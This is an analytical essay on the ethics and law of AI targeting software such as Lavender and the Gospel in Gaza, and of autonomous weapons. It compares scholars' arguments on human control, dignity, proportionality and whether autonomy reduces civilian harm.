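The objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons applies to targeting software only if the officer's whole reason for approving a strike is that the software gave the target a high enough score. An officer, unlike a machine, can refuse a strike out of concern for a family in the house.

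**Dignity.** In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), published five years before the reports on Lavender, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, asked whether Sparrow's argument about respect covered decision support. He answered that a human who makes the decision preserves respect for the target, although the machine may come between them. The person deciding has to understand that another person will be harmed and consider reasons not to do it. By this standard, an officer who asks whether the man still fights and who else is at home has treated him as a person, while one who asks only whether he is male has barely done so or not at all. Pfaff nonetheless defended both decision support and autonomous weapons, arguing that machines that reduce the risk to some people without raising it for anyone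 would serve everyone affected.

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* makes the stronger claim that handing grave decisions to AI can degrade people even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as experts. If that applied to war, a careful officer's approval might not be enough. But Susienka's examples are judges, doctors and others who already owe something to the person in front of them, and an intelligence officer has no such role towards a stranger in Gaza.

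The expressive version of the dignity objection does not apply to targeting software, because the alleged insult is in sending a robot, and in Gaza aircrews dropped the bombs. Many people may find a computer-generated list of names just as insulting, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Wood's argument about deference

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, agrees that a human signature proves little. But Wood (2026) argues that soldiers can keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons, and that targeting software can be the greater moral hazard.

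The argument depends on whether a machine extends a person's will or replaces it. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. The soldier knows the weapon may confuse a tank with a bulldozer, so launches it at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be about. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the soldier was still in control, much as a grenadier controls a grenade without controlling where the fragments go. The weapon carried out a decision the soldier had already made, knowing the risk.

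A decision-support system produces its answer first, so the human starts thinking with that answer already in view. Officers who trust the system more than themselves will begin to defer to it, and Wood holds that an officer who simply defers has stopped acting as a moral agent. This can happen even if the software never controls a weapon.

Wood considers the reply that a senior officer who sets the criteria for a target list does the same thing as a soldier who sets the limits of a drone's search. Wood answers that the soldier must think through the whole engagement in advance, knowing that the weapon will soon be out of reach, whereas the analyst gets involved only after the software has produced its output. But this answer compares a careful soldier with a careless analyst. A soldier can launch a drone on its default settings without thinking about bulldozers, and an analyst can treat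 a name on a list as a lead to investigate. Wood concedes that design and training can greatly affect how people use such software.

Wood also recognises that having control is not the same as acting rightly. By Ukraine's account, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July did what its users wanted, but that did not make the attack morally better. Wood's analysis only partly supports Renic and Schwarz, because it backs their distrust of the human in the loop but denies that autonomous weapons share the same fault.

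### Ethics as calculation

In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz extends the criticism from machines to the moral reasoning that accompanies them, arguing that military ethics has itself come to resemble a computation. One model for this is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. Another is the estimate of civilian deaths that officers make before a strike. In Schwarz's view, such reasoning reduces the people who may die to data points and the person deciding to a component that does the calculation. Schwarz sees ethics as a practice between people that takes time and should be uncomfortable for anyone who decides to kill, and argues that AI, which is built for speed, leaves no room for that practice.

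In an earlier essay, Schwarz suggests why officers might accept this. The essay draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher of the atomic age, who argued that people grow ashamed of being slow and fallible beside their own machines. For example, in the 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 called human personnel a "bottleneck" in the production of targets.

This objection applies equally to autonomous weapons and targeting software, but it also applies to an officer using pencil and paper to enforce a limit of 20 civilians per strike. The Israeli software reportedly gave fractional estimates of the number of civilians in a house, and Kozlovski makes the related complaint that there is no such thing as half a person. That is true, but an estimate of 2.5 people is an average of the possible numbers, used when analysts don't know the actual one. The fault at the Malaka family's house would have been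 bombing it on the basis of an average without finding out who was inside.

Numerical limits can also restrain an army. In earlier Gaza wars the limit on civilian deaths was often zero, and an officer who obeyed it had nothing to deliberate about. Schwarz wants armies to consider "maximally restrictive ideas about the use of violence", and a low fixed limit might restrict them more reliably than a tired officer's conscience.

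Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, goes further than any of these writers and argues that systems which classify a population also legitimise the violence that follows, because a score looks objective even when the data behind it are contested. The state can then present civilian deaths as computational errors, and designers, data engineers, officers and politicians can each disown the decision. Radeljić thinks the technology therefore blurs the distinctions between intended and accidental harm and between soldiers and civilians.

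The point about a score's false authority is a good one, and it applies better to software that ranks people than to most autonomous weapons, since a drone does not give an officer a justification. The title's charge of genocide is harder to sustain, because genocide in law requires an intent to destroy a group. Radeljić suggests, as a deliberate provocation, that genocidal violence might instead emerge from engineered systems. But a classifier cannot supply the intent if Israeli leaders lacked it, and if they had it, the software was one of their instruments and the accusation does not depend on it. Radeljić also concedes that military secrecy makes it difficult to trace civilian harm to an algorithm.

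Another weakness of the argument is that it lumps different systems together. Radeljić lists Lavender among the tools that reportedly automate targeting in Gaza, alongside Pegasus, which is phone spyware, and Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) objects to this habit in debates about military technology and asks critics to name the system they mean, since each kind has its own risks and uses.

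### Would the argument condemn a card file?

An intelligence office could select targets without computers. Clerks would keep an index card on every man in a district and mark it when an informant reported something suspicious. Once a week, an officer would pull the cards with three marks and sign an order to attack the men named on them. The office would sort people into a category, the clerks would do routine work, and the officer would rely on the file. Everything Renic and Schwarz say about targeting software seems to apply to this office too, so either they must condemn much ordinary military intelligence or they have not shown that software is the problem.

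Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves had raised a similar difficulty for the dignity objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), replying to Sparrow that the difference in respect between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018) granted that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity, and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rest their case on dignity alone.

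American practice before Gaza lies between the card file and Lavender. CASTAC (2018), a group of anthropologists who study technology, recounts that American intelligence agencies collected phone metadata in Yemen and Pakistan and used "patterns of life" to estimate how likely someone was to be a terrorist. Remotely piloted drones then carried out the strikes. Anyone who objects to using Lavender because it means killing people on the basis of a statistical profile should also object to the American programme.

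Renic and Schwarz can accept most of this. They say that no single technology causes the problem, and several of their examples are of killing organised through paperwork. Faults in card files do not excuse faults in algorithms, and their argument requires only that software makes the problem worse. There are reasons to think it does, besides the number of names it can produce. A card records a reason, such as an informant's report that a man attended a meeting, and an officer can ask who the informant was. A score computed from many features may come with no reason that even its designers can understand, which Kozlovski describes as the black box problem. People also defer to a computer because it seems more scientific than a clerk.

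The most important difference is how much an officer can learn about the reasons for a suspicion, but this is a difference of degree. An officer using the card file may not be allowed to know the informant's name, and engineers could build software that shows the call or message behind each suspicion. If an army did that and gave its analysts time to read the evidence, the software's results might be easier to challenge than the card file's.

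The critics object, then, to killing people on the basis of a profile that nobody properly examines. Their strongest point is that human approval does not fix this. But some autonomous weapons do not use such profiles. A drone that searches open ground for tanks classifies vehicles rather than people, and the crew can be identified as soldiers because they are in a tank, whatever their phone data suggests. Renic and Schwarz's argument applies less well to that drone than to Lavender.

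## The view that targeting software is a different case and the rules of attack are to blame

Some lawyers and policy researchers think targeting software needs its own analysis, even if nominal human approval protects nobody, because an officer can discard a list of names but nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link. Several legal scholars also make a narrower claim about Gaza. They hold that the main wrong that reporters alleged there lies in orders people gave, such as those on how many civilians a strike could kill and whether officers could bomb family homes. They argue that the software did not determine or require those orders.

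### SIPRI's comparison

SIPRI divides targeting into four phases. Commanders set the aims, staff list targets and choose the means of attack, a force carries out the attack, and someone assesses the result. An autonomous weapon operates only during the attack, but decision-support software can help in almost every phase. For example, one American company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition, and Where's Daddy? tracks people during the attack phase. SIPRI thinks using such software to set overall aims is still mostly an aspiration.

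| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the decision | A person decides in general terms beforehand | A person decides on each target, from what the software shows |
| Stages covered | Carrying out the attack | Listing targets, carrying out the attack, assessing it |
| Role in carrying it out | Applies the force | Informs the person who orders the force |
| How a false identification does harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person accepts it and acts on it |
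| Main safeguards | Limits on target type, area and time; a way to stop it | Users who can challenge, correct or ignore the output |
| Main legal worry | A judgment made before launch may no longer hold | The officer may rely too heavily on the output |

The person who launches an autonomous weapon might decide to attack radar transmitters in a particular valley before noon, and the weapon then picks which one. An officer using a ranked list from targeting software decides whether to attack one named man, but the software has already influenced which men the officer looks at and which facts about them the officer sees first. SIPRI considers this influence on human judgment more complex and wide-ranging than an autonomous weapon's.

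Targeting software and autonomous drones therefore need different safeguards. A limit on the search area would not have helped the shopkeeper who inherited his brother's phone, because he was in the area and on the list. He needed an officer with the time and the evidence to doubt the list. No officer can intervene once a drone is out of contact, so its users have to foresee what might go wrong before they launch it.

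SIPRI also finds many similarities between autonomous weapons and targeting software. Both can fail because of poor data, enemy interference or conditions unlike those in training, and users may not notice until people have been killed. The same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to both, but it is unsettled how far a soldier may rely on a machine to follow them. Investigators may also struggle to trace an error through opaque software and the many people who built, adjusted and used it.

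Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether targeting software does. The Red Cross thinks it does if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how an army uses its weapons. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who has defended the army's process, comes close to agreeing. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, quotes him as calling the Gospel "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system" but still a means of warfare.

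SIPRI's own examples show how easily a system can move from one column of the table to the other. The American Patriot missile battery is decision support in manual mode, where an operator orders each engagement, but an autonomous weapon in "auto-fire" mode, where it engages the selected target itself. SIPRI says that officers who passively approve whatever the software recommends are also using it as a de facto autonomous weapon.

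The case for separate treatment is therefore stronger for the Israeli units that reportedly checked each name independently than for those that reportedly needed only to find the name in Lavender. SIPRI also leaves ethical questions out of its comparison, which shows that the two kinds of system need different safeguards. But an army can wrong someone in the same way through different failures. The family of a man killed because of a false match may have the same complaint whether a drone made the match or an officer accepted it.

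### Why a lawful design may not be enough

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review. They see the difficulty more in how an army uses the systems than in their design, because a large volume of suggested targets makes the law harder to follow. Suppose two units use the same software, but one spends an hour on each name and the other spends 20 seconds. A review of the software alone would reach the same verdict on both.

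The way an army uses software can also change after a review. The American military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey want legal checks at every stage from planning to deployment, and fresh reviews when the software or its use changes. They would also require designers to make the software's reasoning open to inspection, and armies to train operators in their legal duties.

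Their argument only partly supports the view that the rules are to blame, because they also say that developers skipped proper testing in the rush to deploy and that the systems are technically inadequate. They suspect that safeguards for proportionality may be impossible to build into software. Their evidence of inaccuracy in Gaza comes from the same disputed reporting that everyone else uses. But if they are right, the software would still have been unfit for the job even if better orders had reduced the harm.

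### The lawyers who blame the orders

Michael Schmitt's Lieber Institute article gives the clearest legal defence of the software. Schmitt argues that an analyst could do by hand what the Gospel does, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. He also argues that neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian casualties or decides whether to attack, so neither could have determined how many deaths were acceptable. He suggests that failing to use such systems could sometimes break the law, because attackers must take feasible steps to verify a target and the software may find a relevant report that an analyst would have missed.

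Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI, is much more critical of Israel but assigns blame similarly, concluding that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". Those choices include setting a fixed limit on civilian deaths and selecting the bomb. A guided 900-kilogram bomb may hit exactly where the crew aims it and still kill people hundreds of metres away. Even +972 Magazine quoted Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch as saying that the technology was a problem but that how the army used it came down to "human decisions".

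The policy of bombing junior militants at home illustrates the point well, because officers could follow it with a name from any source.

Some lawyers think such strikes may be illegal even if the software correctly identifies a Hamas fighter. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) points out that combatant status does not exist in a war between a state and an armed group, which is how Israel classifies this one. It argues that a Hamas fighter without that status may be attacked only while taking part in hostilities, which a man asleep at home is not doing. On that reading, even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have made these strikes any more lawful. Schmitt, however, includes members of organised armed groups among those whom soldiers may attack. Even then, each strike had to satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions.

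### Andersin's analysis of Lavender

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, examines the three main rules on attacks one by one, and not all of the findings support blaming the orders.

Proportionality applies to each attack separately. Andersin argues that a number fixed in advance cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate, because it covers only civilian harm and not the military advantage weighed against it. Ten civilian deaths might be excessive in a strike on a warehouse guard but not in one that stops a rocket attack on a crowded town. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life, so software could hardly have learned the right answer from them. The commander must make the judgment and remains responsible for it even if the software underestimates how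 many people are in a house. A fixed limit could still be lawful as a ceiling if the commander weighs each attack below it, but +972's sources described the ceiling being wrongly treated as permission.

**Distinction** is partly a problem with the software, since a score cannot determine whether someone's conduct makes him a lawful target. Andersin pays particular attention to facial recognition, which Israel reportedly uses in Gaza. It has the same limitation, because it may identify a man without establishing whether he is a lawful target. Dust, shadows and awkward camera angles also cause false matches. Nobody has shown that Lavender uses face matches, however, so this part of the analysis is about what could go wrong if it did.

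Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target. Andersin recommends policies that give officers more time, limit the tasks such software performs and restrict its use where many civilians live. But Andersin cites a 2021 assessment of that year's Gaza campaign, which found that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms what was not a target. A system trained mainly on militants may treat frequent phone changes as suspicious without learning how many civilians also change phones. The assessment predates the reports on Lavender, and the military may have corrected the problem since. If it did not, the software would have made this mistake whatever limit the military set on civilian deaths.

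### The same rules without the software, and the software with strict rules

One way to test the claim that policy was to blame is to change the policy and the software separately. For strikes on suspected junior fighters, the number of civilians killed alongside the targets is roughly

*deaths = names × share of names officers may strike × civilians killed per strike*

Software mainly increases the number of names, while the rules largely determine what share of them is struck and how many civilians each strike kills. As an invented example, suppose analysts can research 100 names in a month and software can supply 2,000. Strict rules let officers strike one name in ten, and every two strikes kill one civilian on average. Permissive rules let them strike every name, and each strike kills five civilians.

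| | Strict rules | Permissive rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 names, by hand | 10 strikes, 5 civilian deaths | 100 strikes, 500 civilian deaths |
| 2,000 names, with software | 200 strikes, 100 civilian deaths | 2,000 strikes, 10,000 civilian deaths |

In this example, permissive rules alone do more harm than software alone, but most of the deaths occur only when an army has both. In that case, removing the software would prevent 9,500 deaths and tightening the rules would prevent 9,900. These figures add up to nearly twice the total number of deaths, so there is no way to divide the deaths into a share caused by the rules and a share caused by the software.

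The calculation also leaves out people the army targets by mistake. If an officer mistakes a shopkeeper for a militant, the shopkeeper's death does not count toward the limit on civilian deaths. Even a limit of zero would let the officer kill him as he walked alone down an empty road. Strict rules would have to limit civilian deaths to protect people near the target, and also require verification, which is the only protection for someone wrongly chosen as the target.

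Gaza offers rough versions of the two cases. For the first few days after 7 October, the air force bombed largely from its pre-war target list under the new, looser limits. That was close to having permissive rules without mass target generation, and the death toll was already very high. The comparison is imperfect because the Gospel had been in use since 2021 and may have supplied some of the buildings on the list. The strike on the Malaka family's house that November is a clearer example for an individual attack. The military said its target was a tunnel, and the crude estimate of who was inside the house could have led to the same harm if an analyst had found the tunnel by hand.

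The 2021 campaign is closer to the opposite case, because Israel used the Gospel but generally set stricter limits on attacks. It killed far fewer people, as one would expect if the rules of attack were to blame. But the campaign also lasted only 11 days, and Israel was not trying to destroy Hamas, so the difference in deaths cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

### Why cheap targets can make permissive rules usable

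Critics of the software can accept all this and still reply that the policy and the software depend on each other. An order allowing officers to bomb every junior fighter at home has little effect if the army knows the names and addresses of only a few dozen people. According to +972, the order created the demand for names, and the software allowed the army to carry it out on a large scale.

A long list of targets may also change the rules of attack. A staff with three targets can weigh each man's importance against the danger to his neighbours. With 300, it will be tempted to replace that judgment with a fixed limit on civilian deaths, a quick check and a cheap bomb. In +972 Magazine's follow-up, the technology reporter Brian Merchant said, "The problem is what the AI lets militaries do", adding that it gives them a rationale for being more violent. He also said that the problem wasn't with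 the AI, so his remarks support both sides of the argument.

Christopher Elliott's Opinio Juris article suggests a compromise, in which Israel built the tools to help analysts, but after 7 October officers used them to validate targets instead, making them an "accelerant" for revenge. The motive is Elliott's inference, and the former military lawyer Cox rejected it as unsubstantiated. Still, the suggestion would explain how the same software could help careful analysts and later speed up careless killing.

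Some policy decisions are also built into the software. Officers reportedly lowered the score at which a man became a target, a change to a software setting that loosened the rule about whom the army could kill. In a Lieber Institute survey of expert reactions, Klaudia Klonowska makes a similar point about engineers, who choose whose data to label "Hamas operative" and help decide whether 90 per cent accuracy is good enough. Klonowska rejects the idea that such systems are "mere replacements" for analysts, because the systems change how armies understand and conduct war.

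The reply persuasively explains the mass bombing of junior fighters, but not the earliest orders. Commanders raised the limit on civilian deaths on the afternoon of 7 October, about two weeks before officers reportedly received blanket permission to rely on Lavender. Sylvia writes that as the pre-war list ran out, the army apparently shifted towards targets of opportunity, which leave less time to estimate civilian deaths. An army with permissive rules and no Lavender might still have kept bombing, either by making more of these hurried strikes or by bombing whole areas.

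### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a log showing where each target came from. If Lavender supplied few of the targets for the strikes on homes, its critics have exaggerated its importance. If it supplied most of them, investigators would still need to know whether analysts could have found the same men by other means in time.

Comparing units provides another test, because careful and careless units worked under the same general orders on civilian deaths. If careful units killed as many bystanders per strike as careless ones but fewer wrongly identified men, that would suggest the orders caused the deaths of families and poor verification caused the mistaken targeting. Comparing strikes before and after 5 November 2023, when the army tightened its limit on civilian deaths for many low-ranking targets, could show how much the limit mattered. Investigators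 would have to allow for the army's changing supply of bombs and for the ground invasion, which had begun in late October.

Investigators would need the planning papers and messages from October 2023 to learn why commanders adopted the policy on homes, because none of these comparisons would show that. If commanders extended the policy to every rank before asking how many names the software could supply, they probably would have wanted it even without the software. But if they did so because someone told them that Lavender could find tens of thousands of men, the software was part of the reason for the policy.

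## The view that more autonomy can make war less harmful

If permissive orders and hasty approvals caused much of the harm in Gaza, one remedy is to make people decide more slowly, and another is to leave them less to decide once the fighting starts. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, gives the fullest defence of the second remedy in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Arkin had hoped that robots without fear or rage might spare civilians. Heller argues that human judgment in combat is itself the main danger, and that machines will probably come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

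### Instructions written before the fighting

Heller argues that an autonomous weapon applies a rule that people wrote and does not decide anything itself. The rule might be, for example, to fire if a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. On this view, the people who wrote the rule and launched the weapon decided to kill.

The Red Cross objects that someone who launches an autonomous weapon without knowing its exact target arguably does not intend each particular attack. Heller replies that militaries have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within its range, and soldiers laying down barrage fire aim at an area rather than at particular people in it.

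People still have to judge well at some point, and Heller thinks they judge worst under fire. Soldiers in combat rely mostly on quick, intuitive thinking, which is prone to systematic errors. In one series of experiments Heller cites, participants briefly saw men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. They could tell a gun from a phone equally well in both cases, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In a similar experiment, American military cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress.

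The participants were not under fire, so these experiments cannot give an error rate for real battles. Heller also cites estimates that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq together. Reducing misidentification could therefore spare many civilians, but the estimates don't show that a machine would have made fewer mistakes. Some of the errors may have come from bad intelligence, which a machine would have relied on too.

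Heller therefore rejects meaningful human control as a safeguard. Supervisors have the same weaknesses as soldiers, and they may also trust a machine too much or too little. Heller cites the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of too little trust, because the crew ignored their combat system's report that the airliner was climbing. Arkin blamed the disaster partly on the crew's preconceptions. Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful kind of target and establish beforehand that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They do this away from the battlefield, with time to think and argue.

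The war in Gaza gives reason not to expect too much of decisions made in advance. Commanders loosened the limit on civilian deaths within hours of Hamas's attack, and the army reportedly let officers rely on Lavender after one sample check. Both decisions seem to have been hasty, even though nobody making them had to shoot within seconds. A hasty rule can do more damage than one soldier's mistake because it applies to every later attack.

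Heller's other main argument is against objections of principle, such as the claim that killing by machine violates human dignity. Someone who holds such an objection must forbid autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Heller thinks this gets the priorities wrong, and notes that some critics make concessions on this point. Sparrow accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote that reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh a machine's inability to act for the right reasons.

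But many people accept other prohibitions of this kind. They would forbid torturing a prisoner's child even if it saved several lives, so an objection is not mistaken merely because following it can lead to more deaths. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes another argument against autonomous weapons that applies whether or not they outperform soldiers. Heller concedes that nobody can refute someone who thinks death by machine is worse than a higher risk of being killed by mistake. The civilians who would bear that risk might reasonably want a say in the decision.

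### How reliable a machine would have to be

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also defend some autonomous weapons, but they argue from engineering standards rather than by adding up lives. A bridge must withstand ordinary floods, but not every conceivable one. If it collapses in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that others needed. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be. For an autonomous weapon, this level might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. If regulators set the level correctly, and engineers and commanders kept to it, they argue, nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths that still occurred.

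An obvious complaint is that the attacking army makes its own soldiers safer by exposing foreign civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller take this seriously, because they don't think a better total can justify sacrificing some people's safety. They use an example with 20 million people, each facing a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 should expect to die:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
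|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect most people at others' expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves 29 lives but makes a million people five times as likely to die, and those people have a fair complaint. Under the third, some people gain more than others but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the third policy. The attacker's soldiers gain most, but the enemy's civilians gain too if the machines are less likely than soldiers to kill them unjustly. An army may therefore use such weapons only if two conditions hold:

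1. The enemy's civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force.
2. That risk is as low as technology can feasibly make it.

Simpson and Müller expected some weapons to meet both conditions in the air, under water and on nearly uninhabited land. They also suggested machines that would patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack Russian armour and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They called for testing and licensing instead of a ban. But they presented the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because weapons that met them might still make it too easy to go to war.

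The second condition is harder to meet in Ukraine than the first. Where a fibre-optic cable can reach the target, the pilot can stay in control until impact. A drone that finishes the attack on its own might be much safer for civilians than artillery and still fail the second condition, because a cable-guided drone would be safer still. An army could reply that it has too few pilots or too little cable. The strength of that reply depends on what "feasible" means for an army short of both.

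### Riesen's case against a ban

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student in philosophy, argued for continuing to develop autonomous weapons. Bradley Strawser had defended remotely piloted aircraft on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extended this principle to psychological risk (trauma) and moral risk (the burden of being to blame for a wrongful death). A drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but still faces both of these risks. An autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as well as the average piloted drone would spare the pilot from them.

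Blame for a mistake would then often fall on the people who designed, tested and licensed the weapon. Riesen thinks it is better for many people to share the blame than for one young soldier to carry all of it, just as it is better for 100 people to suffer slight pain than for one person to suffer 100 times as much. Riesen admits that sharing responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but replies that it cannot change how a machine behaves. But it could make the designers and testers careless, and the machine's behaviour depends on their work.

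Riesen also argues that robots could reduce harm to the people they are used against. A robot has no life to protect, so its users can require more certainty before it fires, or have it use non-lethal force. Riesen mentions a proposal for a machine that would destroy people's weapons and leave the people alive. The small attack drones in Ukraine have little of this flexibility, because they can search only until the battery runs down and must crash into the target to attack it. As Riesen acknowledges, the argument also applies to remotely piloted machines, so by itself it isn't an argument for autonomy.

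Riesen concludes that these are strong reasons that any case for a ban must outweigh, but that they do not settle whether, all things considered, armies should use the weapons.

### What Schwarz and Renic reply

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, agree with Heller that soldiers are badly flawed, that machines have no free will and that a human supervisor cannot solve every problem. They deny that their objections depend on an idealised view of soldiers.

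Their first reply is that Heller has missed what troubles critics about machine "decisions". A machine can take over a role that once required human judgment without deciding as a person does. Writing a rule in advance is different from judging, at the time, whether to kill the person in view.

They also doubt Heller's precedents. A torpedo that hunts submarines uses narrow criteria to identify targets, while the weapons that worry them would use a much broader set and act with much more autonomy. Soldiers who fire at a suspected position without seeing anyone still understand what it means to kill a person. This distinguishes the soldiers from the machine, but Heller could reply that the officer who launches the machine also understands what killing means.

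Schwarz and Renic argue that the law of war was written for people, who are fallible but can understand one another. Heller answers in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that much of the law depends on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, so that soldiers can follow it. This argument is convincing for a tank crew or a soldier in uniform, but much less so for Gaza, where fighters often wear no uniform. Heller also accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as children playing with realistic toy guns.

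Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller judges war by technical effectiveness alone and treats soldiers as faulty equipment. Part of the disagreement is about mercy, which the law doesn't require towards an enemy who is still fighting. Heller retells a story from the Battle of Anzio in 1944, in which British soldiers saw a German standing in the open, enjoying the spring weather, and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's comrades would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller sympathises with the sergeant, because a soldier who is spared may kill someone later. Anyone who thinks the soldiers did something good has a reason to keep people in the fighting, however accurate autonomous weapons become.

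Most important, Schwarz and Renic say that if people are judged by how they behave in real wars, machines must be too. As evidence that machines now recognise objects about as well as people do, Heller had cited a figure of 94.78 per cent from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods. For telling real guns from fake ones, Heller relied on a figure of nearly 95 per cent, which according to Schwarz and Renic came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither test involved smoke, camouflage or an enemy trying to fool the camera.

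They add that military software often learns from limited or unsuitable data and can fail when conditions change slightly. They also cite the American Project Maven, whose users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. That figure illustrates hurried approval in practice but doesn't measure how well an autonomous weapon performs.

Heller accepted the warning about company figures and restated the test. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting only if it obeys the laws of war there at least as well as soldiers do, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. Machines might pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but in dense cities they might take decades or never pass. Heller promises to join the campaign for a ban if machines never pass.

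This concession brings the two sides closer on what armies should do now, since neither would let an unproven machine pick out people in a crowded street. They still disagree about proven machines, and Schwarz and Renic do not say clearly whether good enough results would change their minds. They sometimes reject any comparison between people and machines, but elsewhere ask only that the comparison use real machines.

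Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, also objects to the comparison, arguing that armies mostly combine people and machines, so the useful question is how well they work together. Heller offers Ukraine as a case where machines replace soldiers directly, but cites a newspaper account of a drone that flew itself after locking onto a man. The account appears to describe terminal guidance, with a person still choosing the target, so it supports Bo's point better than Heller's.

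Bo also raised Lavender, the targeting software Israel has used. Heller found Israel's reliance on it worrying but thought such software would be welcome if it helped soldiers identify targets more accurately. Heller thus applies the same test to targeting software as to autonomous weapons, and would want a human in the loop only where the machine cannot be trusted.

### A guided drone and an unguided shell

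Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, contrasts autonomous weapons with "old-fashioned unguided artillery barrages" and argues that better guidance will let armies use small explosive charges, or none, more often. Deptula commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. Iraq had placed air defences near legally protected sites, so Deptula had aircraft attack the defences with bombs that contained no explosive, which can destroy a target by hitting it directly.

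Much the same reasoning applies to terminal guidance. Suppose soldiers spot a mortar beside a barn and can attack it with artillery or a drone.

| | Unguided shell | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | A person | A person |
| Typical way to miss | Lands away from the aim point | Loses the object or follows a different one |
| Area in danger | Wide, and wider with each extra shell | Usually small, around whatever the drone hits |
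| Last chance to call off the attack | Just before firing | Until the link fails |

The gun crew may have to fire many shells, any of which could hit the barn. The drone will probably do less damage around the mortar, and its pilot can change its course for most of the flight. Someone who accepts the use of shells therefore has little reason to object to the drone merely because software steers it at the end.

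On an empty stretch of front, though, this advantage saves few civilians, because few are there. The drone's own tracking errors are also less dangerous to civilians there. Suppose, for illustration, that the software switches to another vehicle in 5 out of 100 flights. If one nearby vehicle in 100 is civilian, the drone will hit a civilian vehicle by this mistake about once in 2,000 flights. If 95 in 100 are civilian, as they might be in a city, the same error rate will lead to such a hit about once in 21 flights.

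In a city, the drone probably still endangers civilians less than shelling does, and by a wider margin, because a barrage would put the whole street at risk. But shelling is often the wrong comparison there, because proportionality may forbid it, leaving a piloted drone or no attack at all. Unlike a drone that has lost its link, a piloted drone can turn away when a family steps out of a doorway. And if the army would otherwise have held its fire, even an accurate drone adds to the danger. A commander who rightly refused to shell a street might agree to send in a drone because it is more precise, which would leave the people living there less safe.

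A drone that selects its own target needs a stricter test, because nobody looks at the object before the attack begins. Using one on open ground with only armoured vehicles on it might still meet Simpson and Müller's conditions. In a city, it could recognise exactly what its makers trained it to recognise and still kill bystanders, as in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### Counting civilian harm per strike

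To settle whether autonomy spares civilians, researchers would need to know how many civilians are killed or injured per strike, with separate figures for artillery, piloted drones, drones with terminal guidance and drones that select their own targets. For each strike, they would also need to know the intended target, what the weapon hit, whether any link to an operator was working, and how many civilians were nearby. Without that last figure, drones used in towns could look worse than shells fired at trenches with no civilians around, even if drones would harm far fewer civilians in the same place.

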